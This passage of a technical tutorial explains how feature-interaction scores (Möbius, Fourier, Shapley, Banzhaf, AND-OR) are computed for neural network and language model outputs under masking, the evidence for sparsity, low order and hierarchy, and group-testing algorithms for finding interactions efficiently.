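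Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are easier to reach through the Möbius coefficients. At the maximum order ℓ, Shapley-Taylor divides each M(U) equally among all the sets of size ℓ inside U. The trio of clues contains three pairs, so each gets 6/3 = 2. Faith-Shap starts from M(T) and adds a correction for every larger set U that contains T and has more than ℓ features. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the correction is

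(−1)^(ℓ−t) × t/(ℓ+t) × C(ℓ, t) × C(u−1, ℓ)/C(u+ℓ−1, ℓ+t) × M(U).

For a pair of clues this is 1/2 × 6 = 3. For a single clue it is −1/6 × 6 = −1, and adding the clue's own effect of 1 gives the zero in the earlier table.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the coefficients come from a surrogate, the converted scores describe the surrogate. Even an exact conversion doesn't correct errors in the surrogate's fit to the network.

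### AND and OR interactions

A Möbius coefficient is an AND interaction because its effect appears only when every feature of the set is present. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give the example of "take it easy", which means "calm down" only when all three words are present. In "this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective alone makes the review negative. They call this an OR interaction, an effect that appears when at least one feature of the set is present.

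The OR score of a single feature is the drop in output when the experimenter deletes it from the full input. For a pair, it is

f(all but i) + f(all but j) − f(all) − f(all but both).

AND scores start from an empty input and add features, while OR scores start from the full input and remove them. When the input has two copies of one fact and either copy raises the output from 0 to 1, the AND scores are +1 for each copy and −1 for the pair. The OR scores are 0 for each copy and +1 for the pair, which is a more natural description. With ten copies, the AND version needs 1,023 terms, all +1 or −1, and the OR version needs only one.

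AND interactions alone can reproduce any f exactly, with only one possible set of scores, and so can OR interactions alone. For "never" and "fails", the AND scores are −1 for each word and +3 for the pair, and the OR scores are +2 for each word and −3 for the pair. The pair's score changes sign although the table is the same, so a negative OR score doesn't mean the same thing as a negative AND score.

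Li and Zhang allow both kinds in one explanation. There are then about twice as many terms as outputs, and infinitely many combinations fit perfectly. They choose the one whose scores have the smallest total absolute size. The procedure, which *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* also uses, works as follows:

1. Assign half of each output to an AND part and half to an OR part.
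2. For each mask, introduce an adjustable amount γ that moves from the OR part to the AND part.
3. Compute the AND scores of the first part and the OR scores of the second.
4. Adjust the γ values until the total absolute size of all the scores is as small as possible.

On the two-word table, this gives an OR interaction of −1 and an AND interaction of +2. Either word alone makes the review sound negative, but both together make it sound positive. The total size is 3, compared with 5 for AND scores alone. This description is appealing, but the pair's AND score changed from +3 to +2 even though the model did not. The procedure also needs the output for all 2^n masks, so it is practical for a dozen features but not for a hundred.

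*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare open language models on the same prompts. In one prompt, "fly" and "airspace" had an OR interaction of −0.53 on the log-odds of the next word, "rules", meaning that either word was enough to lower the log-odds by 0.53. Interactions that two models shared tended to involve fewer words than those found in only one model. The positive and negative effects of the unshared interactions often largely cancelled, and Lou and colleagues suggest that these interactions are noise specific to one model.

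### How errors grow

Measurement error could also produce such a pattern. Suppose there are ten features, and the measured output with all of them removed is too high by 0.1. Every Möbius coefficient is computed using this output, so all 1,024 change by 0.1, upwards for even orders and downwards for odd ones. A search that reported every coefficient with magnitude above 0.05 would find false interactions of every order. In the Fourier transform, the same error changes each coefficient by 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001.

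Random errors behave similarly. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the Möbius coefficient for a set of t features adds or subtracts 2^t of these errors. Its standard deviation is therefore σ × 2^(t/2), which is 2σ for a pair and 32σ for a set of ten. A Fourier coefficient averages the errors over all the masks, so with ten features its standard deviation is σ/32, whatever the order.

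*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports the same sensitivity for AND and OR interactions, particularly those of high order. Li and Zhang reduce it by letting each output shift during the fit by up to 5% of the difference between the outputs for the full and empty inputs. This removes many small terms, but it can't distinguish an error from a weak interaction of the same size.

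The Fourier transform also limits the average error from leaving out small terms. Its parity functions are orthogonal, meaning the product of any two different ones averages to zero over all masks, so the surrogate's mean squared error equals the sum of the squared errors in its coefficients. Leaving out 1,000 Fourier coefficients of 0.01 gives a root-mean-square error of √(1,000 × 0.0001) = 0.32. The functions in the Möbius transform overlap, so omitted terms can add up. If 1,000 omitted Möbius coefficients are all +0.01, the prediction for the full input is too low by 10. In the Fourier case, the prediction for a single mask could also be off by 10, but the root-mean-square error over all masks would still be 0.32.

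Kang and colleagues say they moved from the Möbius transform to the Fourier transform in *SPEX* because their earlier algorithm amplified noise and so failed in practice. Converting Fourier coefficients to other interaction scores brings back some of this amplification. An error of 0.01 in the Fourier coefficient of five features becomes 0.32 in their Banzhaf interaction, because the formula multiplies the coefficient by −32. The true value grows by the same factor, so large coefficients remain trustworthy, but a long list of converted high-order scores may consist mostly of magnified errors. A Möbius score obtained this way also adds up the errors of every larger set that contains T.

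### Which score answers which question

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How much does one feature change another's effect, on average over random masks? | Banzhaf interaction |
| The same, but with every number of other features equally likely? | Shapley interaction |
| What does a combination add when nothing else is present? | Möbius, or AND |
| What happens when someone deletes a combination from the full input? | OR |
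| How can features and pairs share out one output exactly? | Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap |
| Which formula of limited order best predicts random masks? | Faith-Banzhaf |

For a search through a long prompt, the Banzhaf interaction is a good default because it needs only one Fourier coefficient and uses all kinds of masks. But an average over random masks may be a poor guide to the model's behavior on the actual prompt, in which every word is present. Someone who wants to shorten or repair that prompt should also measure the OR score directly. This leaves almost all of the prompt in place and takes four queries for a pair of words or 16 for a set of four, such as the set that SPEX found in the trolley problem.

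## The structure that makes the search feasible

All of these scores are easy to compute from a complete table of outputs, but that table is too large to fill in for a long prompt, and recovering an arbitrary f requires all 2^n queries. Kang and colleagues point out in *Learning to Understand* that exact Shapley values have the same problem, and that tools such as SHAP work only because real models are not arbitrary functions.

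Search methods rely on up to three assumptions about f: that few coefficients are large (sparsity), that these belong to small sets (low order), and that when a large set matters, its smaller subsets tend to matter too (hierarchy). As a rough rule from compressed sensing, the number of queries grows with the number of large coefficients times the logarithm of the number of candidate sets. With 100 features and no limit on order, there are 2^100 candidates, whose base-2 logarithm is 100. Limiting sets to at most five features leaves 79,375,496 candidates and lowers the logarithm to about 26. Butler and colleagues used this rule to set their budget of α·n·log₂(n) masks, assuming that the number of large coefficients is proportional to n. Hierarchy narrows the search further, because only 98 of the 161,700 possible trios contain a given important pair.

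### Sparsity

The most direct test is to query every mask and count the large coefficients. Kang and colleagues did this with about 20 features, on ten inputs from each of three tasks. Two tasks, film reviews and multiple-choice questions, used BERT models. The third, breast cancer diagnosis, used a tree model rather than a neural network. In all three, a few thousand of the roughly one million Möbius coefficients brought R² close to 1.

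For longer inputs, the evidence comes from surrogates. Butler and colleagues fitted a tree-based surrogate to film reviews of 256 to 512 words and to captioned images with 60 to 85 features, then discarded all but its largest Fourier coefficients. About 200 were enough to predict as well as the whole surrogate, which is very few given that a 300-word review has 44,850 pairs of words. But the test shows only how far the surrogate can be shortened, and doesn't cover network behaviour that the surrogate missed. *SPEX* also reports that only about 10^−100 percent of the possible Fourier coefficients in its surrogates are non-zero. This is mostly because there are 2^n possible coefficients, so any list short enough to store would be a tiny share of them.

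Two studies from 2026 counted AND and OR interactions in newer models. Lou and colleagues selected ten content words in each prompt and queried open language models of up to 14 billion parameters under all 1,024 masks of those words, leaving the other words in place. They report 50 to 150 salient interactions per prompt, or 2% to 7% of the 2,046 possible. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) covered image classifiers, a 3D shape classifier, and language models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with nine or ten features per input. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10 to 79 depending on the model and was fairly stable across model sizes. The 100 largest interactions predicted the outputs with an R² of 0.997.

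Some of this fit would occur by chance, since it uses 100 terms for about 1,000 outputs. If 1,024 outputs were pure noise, their 100 largest Fourier coefficients would still capture about 43% of the variation, but that is far below the R² of 0.997 here. The fitting procedure also favours sparse answers because it minimises the total size of the interactions, and it gives a lower count than AND or OR interactions alone would. However, it can't make arbitrary outputs sparse, because matching an arbitrary table of 1,024 outputs exactly takes about 1,024 terms, whichever terms the procedure picks.

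A more serious problem is that we can't tell from ten words how the number of salient interactions grows with the length of the prompt. A 100-word prompt would have 500 to 1,500 if the number grows in proportion to the number of words, but 5,500 to 16,500 if it grows in proportion to the number of pairs, and a search would then need far more queries.

The samples are also small. Lou and colleagues used 20 prompts from each of two datasets and looked only at the next word. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* checks sparsity on 20 inputs. Butler and colleagues measured sparsity on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. These models are all much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, which Lou and colleagues excluded because of the cost. The stability from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters is encouraging, but expecting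 the same of a frontier model writing a long answer is an extrapolation.

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) counted influential tokens instead of interactions. They measured how strongly the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B responds to small changes in each of 256 tokens. Only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half of it. Every token had some influence, however. The first and last tokens consistently had the most, which suggests that position accounts for part of the concentration.

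### The count depends on the transform

A few thousand Möbius coefficients, 200 Fourier coefficients and 50 to 150 AND-OR interactions are not comparable numbers, because a function can be sparse in one transform and dense in another. With three features:

| Function | Möbius coefficients | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| AND: 1 if all three are kept, otherwise 0 | one, equal to 1 | eight, each +1/8 or −1/8 |
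| Parity: +1 if an even number are kept, −1 if odd | eight: 1, three of −2, three of +4, and −8 | one, equal to 1 |
| OR: 1 if at least one is kept, otherwise 0 | seven, each +1 or −1 | eight: 7/8, and seven of −1/8 |

The AND of three features has a single non-zero Möbius coefficient because it is itself one of the Möbius building blocks. Each of its Fourier coefficients is an average of signed outputs over all eight masks. Only the mask that keeps all three features gives a non-zero output, so each coefficient is either 1/8 or -1/8. The parity function is one of the Fourier building blocks, but the Möbius transform represents it as a weighted sum of ANDs, in which the larger ANDs correct the total from the smaller ones.

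Parity can occur in ordinary text. In "It is not true that the film is not good", deleting either "not" reverses the meaning, and deleting both restores it. If f is +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, the only non-zero Fourier coefficient is the one for the pair of "not"s, and it equals 1.

The choice of transform matters less when each interaction involves few features. An AND of t features has 2^t nonzero Fourier coefficients, which is 32 for five features but 1,048,576 for twenty. A function with 50 ANDs of at most five features therefore has at most 1,600 nonzero Fourier coefficients. Likewise, a parity of t features has 2^t nonzero Möbius coefficients.

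### What the proofs of sparsity require

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a network has few salient Möbius interactions under three conditions:

- No interaction has more than a fixed number of features.
- The average output never falls as the experimenter keeps more features.
- The average output doesn't collapse when features are missing. With m′ features kept, it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m kept, for some constant p. If p is 1.5, halving the number of features leaves at least 35% of the average output.

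The proof uses the average output for a given number of kept features, which is a weighted sum of the total effect of all single features, the total effect of all pairs, and so on. If this average rises slowly, the totals can't be very large, so only a limited number of effects can be large, unless positive and negative effects cancel. For example, a thousand effects of +1 and a thousand of −1 add up to zero. The bound therefore contains a factor η, the share of the total absolute effect that remains after cancellation, and becomes useless as η approaches zero.

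Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on 1,000 sentences with three language models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using ten words per sentence. The average output rose steadily for 85% to 90% of the sentences, and p was about 0.9 to 1.5. Of 1,024 possible interactions, 29 to 51 were salient on average, compared with bounds of 184 to 293. The limit on order in this test was nine words, so it excluded only the set of all ten. Sentences that violated the second condition had more salient interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but their interactions were still sparse.

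Zhang and colleagues drop the limit on interaction order. They still require the average output to rise, and also require its slope to change only slightly with each extra feature. The number of interactions larger than ε is then at most B/(ηε), where B is the smallest total effect that can reproduce the average outputs. If the average rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, B is about 1. For that B and ε = 0.02, the bound is 133 when η is 0.376, the mean they measured for language models, and 1,000 when η is 0.05.

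They found η above 0.1 for 96.6% of the inputs to language models and 86.9% of those to image classifiers. But η can be computed only from the complete list of interactions, so nobody can check whether the bound is useful for a 100-word prompt. The proofs make it less surprising that small experiments find sparsity, but they don't guarantee sparsity for long inputs.

Ren and colleagues also list cases in which Möbius interactions are not sparse. These include random noise in the outputs, periodic functions, tasks such as judging whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, and large ORs, as when any one of many blue patches is enough to recognise the sky. They argue that such a group of patches can be treated as a single concept, which is what an explicit OR interaction does.

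### Low order

In the full transforms by Kang and colleagues, low-order coefficients were enough for a good fit on nearly all inputs. Ren and colleagues found that high-order interactions were close to zero in their three language models. They argue that an interaction among 100 features would be an overfitted pattern, since masking any one of them would switch it off.

Some ordinary tasks depend on a high-order interaction. If a prompt lists 20 numbers and asks for their sum, a model that adds correctly needs all 20. This is a single AND of order 20, so f is perfectly sparse in the Möbius transform but not low-order. Only about one random mask in a million keeps all 20 numbers, so a surrogate could omit the interaction and still have an excellent R² on random masks. An AND that adds 1 to the output contributes a variance of 0.25 if it has one feature, 0.03 if it has five, and 0.001 if it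 has ten. Evidence from random masks that f is low-order is therefore weak evidence about the full prompt, where every feature is present.

The long-input results from SPEX can't settle the question either, because its decoder was set to recover interactions among at most about five features and would have missed any larger ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier, VGG-16, on separate halves of a dataset and compared their interactions. The copies shared over 70% of the first-order effects but only 33% of the sixth-order ones. Medium- and high-order interactions weakened early in training, then grew as the network began to overfit. Assuming that interactions are low-order may therefore be safer for general skills than for memorised material.

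#### The argument from sensitivity

The theoretical case for low order is based on sensitivity, which measures how much the output changes when one feature changes. For masks, the influence of a feature is the average of ((f(S) − f(S′))/2)², where S′ differs from S only in that feature. This influence equals the sum of F(T)² over all sets T that contain the feature. Adding up the influences of all features counts a pair's squared coefficient twice, a trio's three times, and so on. Dividing this total by the variance of f therefore gives the average order, weighted by squared coefficients. For "never" and "fails", the total influence is 1.25 and the variance is 0.6875, so the average order is 1.8. If the average order is 2, sets of ten or more features can account for at most a fifth of the variance.

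*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) notes that sensitivity is also related to the depth of the decision tree needed to compute a function. According to earlier research reviewed by Haris and colleagues, transformers learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older type of network. They also struggle to learn parity, even though they can represent it. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related bias for transformers with random weights. For long enough inputs, almost every setting of the weights gives a function with at least one input where changing any single symbol leaves the output the same. The theory also predicts that transformers are effectively unable to learn FIRST, a function that depends only on the first symbol, but they learned it in experiments at practical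 input lengths.

Haris and colleagues estimate how much weight lies at order 15 or above for inputs of 256 tokens. Sensitivity alone gives upper bounds from 0.003 of the total weight for GPT-2 to 0.19 for RoBERTa. A tighter method, noise stability, lowers these to 0.0005 and 0.02. The total includes the square of the average output, which R² leaves out, so a model whose output hardly varies would also get a low figure. The cutoff of 15 is also well above the limit of five that SPEX assumes.

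This theory describes how a network's output varies across different inputs, while an interaction search uses masked versions of one input. A general bias towards low sensitivity makes it more plausible that f is low-order for a given prompt, but the sum of 20 numbers shows that we can't rely on f being low-order.

### Hierarchy

To measure hierarchy, Butler and colleagues defined the direct subset rate. It starts from the k largest Fourier coefficients. For each of their sets, remove one feature at a time and record what fraction of the resulting smaller sets are also on the list. The rate is the average of these fractions. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to these sets:

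| Set | Sets left after removing one feature | Fraction on the list |
|---|---|---|
| empty | none | 1 (by convention) |
| "never" | empty | 1 |
| "fails" | empty | 1 |
| "never", "impress" | "never"; "impress" | 1/2 |

The direct subset rate is 3.5/4, or 7/8. The staircase rate is the share of sets that can be built up one feature at a time without leaving the list. It is 100% here because the last set can be built from "never". The strong hierarchy rate is the share of sets whose subsets are all on the list. It is 75% because "impress" is missing.

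Butler and colleagues took 20 inputs from each of two tasks, film reviews and captioned images, and ran SPEX on each until its surrogate reached an R² above 0.9. The direct subset rate was consistently above 80% and the staircase rate was nearly 100%. The strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as k grew. They use these results to justify a tree-based search, which finds large interactions through smaller ones.

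Single words inflate the direct subset rate. A single word scores 1 whenever the empty set is on the list, and the coefficient of the empty set is just the average of f. A list with the empty set, 165 single words and 34 pairs would score 83% even if none of the words in the pairs were on the list individually. The staircase rate of nearly 100% rules out this extreme case. But if half of a review's words are on the list, a randomly chosen pair has about a 75% chance of containing at least one of them, so the staircase rate also needs a comparison with chance.

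Butler and colleagues measured hierarchy only on the coefficients that SPEX recovered. SPEX decodes each coefficient separately and doesn't assume hierarchy, which supports the result. However, it misses high-order interactions and left up to 10% of the variation unexplained. If it missed large isolated interactions, the true rates of hierarchy are lower.

The Fourier transform also produces hierarchy by itself. A three-way AND has eight coefficients of equal size, one for every subset, so it scores 100% on all three measures. An OR also has a coefficient for every subset. We should therefore expect high rates from any network whose interactions are mostly ANDs and ORs, and these rates don't show that the network builds large interactions out of small ones. The same AND has no hierarchy in the Möbius transform. A search can use the coefficients of smaller subsets regardless of why they are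 there, as long as they are large enough to find. The sentence with two "not"s is an exception, because its pair has a large Fourier coefficient and its single words have none. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their method does worse on functions of this kind.

A separate line of theory explains why networks might learn hierarchical functions more easily. In *The staircase property* (2021), Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues study functions in which each high-order Fourier coefficient can be reached through a chain of lower-order ones. An example is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each x is +1 or −1. The term x₁x₂x₃ alone doesn't qualify because it has no lower-order terms to build on. They prove that certain networks, trained layer by layer, can learn staircase functions in polynomial time, because each term gives the network a starting point for learning the next.

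*The merged-staircase property* (2022) weakens the requirement. The sets need only have an order in which each adds at most one feature that no earlier set contained. The paper shows that this is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for two-layer networks to learn sparse functions efficiently by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. But this property doesn't guarantee the hierarchy the search needs. The sets {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2, 3} satisfy it, although none of the three pairs is present. As with sensitivity, the theory describes the function a network learns over all its inputs, not the effect of masking one of them.

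### Checking the assumptions on a new model

Anyone planning a search can test most of this with a few thousand queries. A good start is to choose 12 features, or divide the text into 12 chunks, and compute a full Fourier transform from all 4,096 masks. Querying them takes about seven minutes at ten queries a second. The next step is to count how many of the largest Fourier coefficients it takes to cover 95% of the variance. For pure noise, the count would be more than 2,000. If it is only 50, f is sparse at this scale.

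The same table allows a fairer test of hierarchy. We can compute the direct subset rate for sets of two or more features only, then replace each of these sets with a random set of the same size and compute the rate again. The difference between the two rates measures how much hierarchy there is beyond chance.

Low order can be tested at full length by adapting noise stability to masks:

1. Draw a random mask and query the model.
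2. Copy the mask, but give each feature a 10% chance of a fresh coin toss that decides whether to keep it. Query the model again.
3. Repeat this for about 500 pairs of masks and compute the correlation c between the first and second outputs.

An interaction of order t contributes a correlation of 0.9^t, so a purely additive model gives 0.90, a model with only pairwise Fourier terms gives 0.81, and one with only fifth-order terms gives 0.59. If the measured correlation is c, the share of the variance at order 6 or above is at most (0.9 − c)/(0.9 − 0.9^6), which is 14% when c is 0.85. With 500 pairs, c has a standard error of about 0.01, so this bound could plausibly be from 7% to 20%. Because the test uses random masks, it would miss the sum of 20 numbers. Deleting one item at a time from the full prompt can reveal that case, because a high-order AND is likely if each of many deletions destroys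 the answer.

No comparable test exists for sparsity at full length. The experimenter has to run the search and see whether the surrogate predicts the outputs for new masks. A low R² could mean that f is not sparse or that there were too few queries. If doubling the number of queries barely raises R², a shortage of queries is probably not the main problem.

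## Group testing and the sparse Möbius transform

If only a few Möbius coefficients are large, an experimenter can look for them by testing coefficients in groups instead of one at a time, a method that comes from blood testing.

### Pooled blood tests

In the 1940s the United States had to screen large numbers of conscripts for syphilis, which few of them had. In *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, Dorfman (1943) proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and a positive result means at least one man in it is infected. If 10 of 1,000 men are infected, pools of ten take 100 tests. At most ten pools test positive, so retesting their members individually takes at most another 100 tests.

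This scheme is adaptive because the first results determine whom to retest. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) concentrates on nonadaptive designs, which fix every pool in advance so that a laboratory can run all the tests at once. *Learning to Understand* (Kang and colleagues) gives a small nonadaptive design with three pools and six features, which here are the words of the film review. A 1 means that the pool contains the word.

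| Pool | Her | acting | never | fails | to | impress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one word is responsible for an effect. If pools 1 and 3 test positive and pool 2 tests negative, the word must be "never", the only word whose column is 1, 0, 1. The design can identify any of the six words because their columns all differ. Two tests would not be enough, since they have only four possible results for six words.

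The design fails when two words are responsible. "Never" and "impress" together make all three pools positive, and so does "Her" alone. Identifying sets of up to t features requires a design in which every combination of up to t columns gives a different result. This takes a number of pools proportional to t log n, whereas checking each feature separately takes n tests.

### Why removing words works like a pooled test

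A Möbius coefficient M(T) contributes to the output only if the mask keeps every feature in T. Masking a pool of words therefore removes this contribution if the pool contains at least one of T's features. The blood test follows the same OR rule, with infected men in place of T's features. A Fourier coefficient needs a different decoder because its contribution changes sign when the mask removes an odd number of its features.

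However, the blood test is used to find one set of infected men, while f contains many interactions. Each query returns the sum of all the coefficients that the mask leaves switched on. Kang and colleagues' Sparse Möbius Transform algorithm therefore first separates the coefficients into bins, then runs the pooled tests on each bin.

### A worked example

To illustrate this, Kang and colleagues keep only the four largest coefficients for "Her acting never fails to impress". The sets and values used here are invented, but they produce the same pattern of bins. The coefficients are −1 for "never", −1 for "fails", +3 for the pair, and +1 for "never", "fails" and "impress" together. The experimenter doesn't know these sets or values and can only query f.

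The first step is to pick two words, say "never" and "fails", and query all four ways of keeping or removing them, with the rest of the review unchanged. The output is +2 for the full review, −1 without "never", −1 without "fails", and 0 without either. The Möbius transform of these four outputs gives four sums, the last of which is 2 − (−1) − (−1) + 0 = +4. Each sum is a bin that merges all the coefficients involving the same subset of the two chosen words (both, only "never", only "fails", or neither), which is called aliasing. A second split, on "to" and "impress", groups the same coefficients differently.

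| Split | Bin | Sum | Coefficients inside (unknown to the experimenter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never", "fails" | neither word | 0 | none |
| | "never" only | −1 | "never" |
| | "fails" only | −1 | "fails" |
| | both words | +4 | the pair and the trio |
| "to", "impress" | neither word | +1 | "never", "fails" and the pair |
| | "to" only | 0 | none |
| | "impress" only | +1 | the trio |
| | both words | 0 | none |

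The next step is to find out which bins are singletons. The experimenter repeats each split with one more word removed throughout, once for each of the six words, and computes

y = 1 − (the bin's sum with the extra word removed)/(the bin's original sum).

In a singleton, y is 1 if the word belongs to the set and 0 otherwise. For the "impress" only bin, y is 1 for "never", "fails" and "impress" and 0 for the other words, which identifies the trio and its value of +1. Any other value of y means the bin is mixed. For example, removing "impress" lowers the +4 bin to +3, so y is 1/4. The "neither" bin of the second split also has a sum of +1, but removing "never" changes it to −1, so y is 2. A bin whose sums are all zero is empty.

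In the last step, peeling, the experimenter takes the trio's coefficient of +1, found in the second split, and subtracts it from the mixed bin in the first split. This leaves +3, which the ratios now show is the coefficient of the pair "never" and "fails". The other two coefficients are already singletons in the first split, so all four are known. Subtracting the three coefficients in the remaining mixed bin leaves zero, which confirms the result.

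The two splits need eight queries, seven of them distinct because both include the full review. Repeating all eight with each of the six words removed brings the total to 56, compared with 64 to test every possible mask. Only 29 of the 56 are distinct, because removing "never" twice is the same as removing it once. If every interaction were a single word, the three pools in the earlier table could replace the six separate removals.

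### Splitting a longer text

With more features, the same procedure needs more bins. Kang and colleagues make three splits, each using b pools to produce 2^b masks and 2^b bins. With 100 coefficients and 128 bins per split, a coefficient placed at random has a 46% chance of being alone in its bin in any one split and an 84% chance of being alone in at least one of the three. Peeling can usually recover the rest.

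Splitting on individual words works badly when interactions involve only a few words. If the experimenter picks eight words from a text of 100, about 65% of five-word interactions would contain none of them and would all fall into the same one of the 256 bins. Splitting on larger pools of words spreads the coefficients more evenly across the bins. If each pool contains about 13% of the words, it has an even chance of including at least one word from a set of five.

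The total number of queries is splits × masks per split × (repeats + 1). For 100 words, with three splits of 256 masks and one repeat for each word, this is 3 × 256 × 101 = 77,568. If 40 pools were enough to identify each set, the total would be 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488.

### The two recovery theorems

Let K be the number of non-zero Möbius coefficients. Kang and colleagues prove two results that hold for large n, each with a failure probability that shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

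- If the K sets are a uniformly random choice from all 2^n subsets, and K grows no faster than 2^(n/3), the algorithm recovers every coefficient exactly with O(Kn) queries and O(Kn²) computing time. "O" means "at most proportional to".
- If the K sets are a random choice from those with at most t features, O(Kt log n) queries are enough. Here t can grow no faster than about n^0.409, and K no faster than some power of n. This version tolerates noise if each bin's sum has an independent random error of fixed size and all the non-zero coefficients have the same magnitude. Kang and colleagues say that in practice a minimum magnitude is enough.

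The first theorem's assumption doesn't fit language, because a random subset of a 100-word text has about 50 words. The second theorem's assumption fits better, but with n = 100 and t = 5, about 95% of the eligible sets have exactly five words, whereas many important interactions in real texts involve only one or two words.

The more serious problem is that both theorems assume the sets are unrelated. In real networks, large interactions tend to contain smaller ones, as in the film review. A pool separates "never fails" from "never fails impress" only if it contains "impress" but neither of the other words. When each pool contains 13% of the words, about 10% of pools do this. Eight pools therefore leave the two sets in the same bin 44% of the time, compared with 0.4% for two unrelated sets of five words. About 8% of the time the two sets share a bin in all three splits, and then peeling can't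 separate them.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge the assumption but argue that correlation should help, because finding one interaction gives a clue about where others are. Correlation does help an algorithm designed to use such clues, but their algorithm does not use them.

### Simulations and real models

The algorithm recovered f perfectly in simulations that satisfied the first theorem's assumptions, with 100 coefficients and up to 1,000 features. For 1,000 features, Kang and colleagues report using 10^−294 percent of the possible masks, which is roughly 100,000 queries.

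The number of queries needed by the version for small interactions hardly depended on n, as the theory predicts. However, this version did not consistently reach zero error, and Kang and colleagues suggest that 1,000 features may be too few for the large-n theory to apply fully. They also timed the algorithm on functions with ten interactions of five features each. Beyond 100 features, it was the only method tested that remained feasible, because SHAP-IQ and a regression for Faith-Shap became too slow.

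Tolerating noise can require many queries. One simulation with 500 features and 500 coefficients used 1,000 pools to identify the sets, twice as many as removing each feature separately would take. With three splits of about 500 bins each, one input would need roughly 1.5 million queries.

Kang and colleagues tested real models on the same three tasks as the sparsity check. The inputs were much shorter than in the simulations: 30 measurements for breast cancer diagnosis, film reviews of 17 to 38 words, and multiple-choice questions about 15-sentence passages. They compared R² for surrogates with equal numbers of terms. For diagnosis and film reviews, their surrogates did much better than single-feature scores, with up to twice the R² in some examples. The difference was small for multiple-choice questions, probably because one sentence usually contains the answer.

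These results show that interactions improve a surrogate, but they are weaker evidence for the search algorithm. All the competing methods gave one score per feature, so the tests don't show whether an ordinary regression with pairwise terms would have done as well. Kang and colleagues used the algorithm only to choose the sets of features, then re-estimated the coefficients by regression on random masks. That regression can correct wrong coefficients but can't add an interaction the algorithm missed.

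### Why noise defeats it

Kang and colleagues gave up this algorithm in *SPEX* because the Möbius transform amplifies noise. The second theorem avoids this problem by assuming that noise of the same size is added to every bin after the transform. In a real experiment, the errors are in the network's outputs, and the transform combines them.

A bin's sum adds and subtracts 2^j outputs, where j is the number of pools that its sets touch. With eight pools, a typical bin has j = 4 and combines 16 outputs. If each output differs from a sparse function by an independent error of about 0.05, the error in that bin is about 0.2. In the bin whose sets touch all eight pools, the error is about 0.8, which is enough to hide a coefficient of 0.5. The ratios are then no longer close to 0 or 1, and the decoder may reject a true singleton or report the wrong set. Peeling spreads the mistake by subtracting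 the wrong coefficient from bins in the other splits.

These deviations come from weak interactions as well as random error. Even a network that always gives the same output for a given input has many weak interactions, which have the same effect as noise on a decoder designed for exact zeros.

### Choosing each query after seeing the last answer

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the sets are unrelated. Its main algorithm chooses masks as it goes rather than all in advance, splitting one bin at a time and abandoning any bin whose sum is zero. On the film review, with the same four coefficients, it needs only nine distinct queries.

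| Words kept | f | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| all six | +2 | All the coefficients add up to +2. |
| never fails to impress | +2 | Sets with "Her" or "acting" add up to 0, so the search drops them. |
| to impress | 0 | Every remaining set contains "never" or "fails". |
| fails to impress | −1 | Sets with "fails" but not "never" add up to −1, and sets with "never" to +3. |
| fails | −1 | The coefficient of "fails" is −1. |
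| never to impress | −1 | Sets with "never" but not "fails" add up to −1, and sets with both to +4. |
| never | −1 | The coefficient of "never" is −1. |
| never fails | +1 | Subtracting the two known coefficients leaves +3 for the pair. |
| never fails impress | +2 | Subtracting the three known coefficients leaves +1 for the trio. |

The savings come from queries that return zero, such as the second, which eliminates every set that contains "Her" or "acting" (48 of the 64 possible sets).

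For K interactions of at most t features, this fully adaptive algorithm needs O(Kt log(n/t)) queries. Erginbas and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor proportional to log K in the worst case. But each query has to wait for the previous answer. A second, partially adaptive algorithm fixes its pools in advance and splits all the surviving bins at once, so the number of rounds doesn't depend on K. A hybrid starts this way, then searches each surviving bin separately.

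The table compares the methods for K = 200, t = 5 and n = 100. The figures omit constant factors, so they show only how the methods scale.

| Method | Queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed masks (Kang and colleagues) | 6,600 | 1 |
| Partially adaptive | 22,000 | 108 |
| Hybrid | 6,600 | 1,030 |
| Fully adaptive | 4,300 | 4,300 |

If a query takes one second, running 4,300 one after another takes 72 minutes. An experimenter who can run hundreds of queries in parallel would finish a fixed design in under a minute. Adaptive search makes more sense when each query requires a lot of compute, such as retraining a model.

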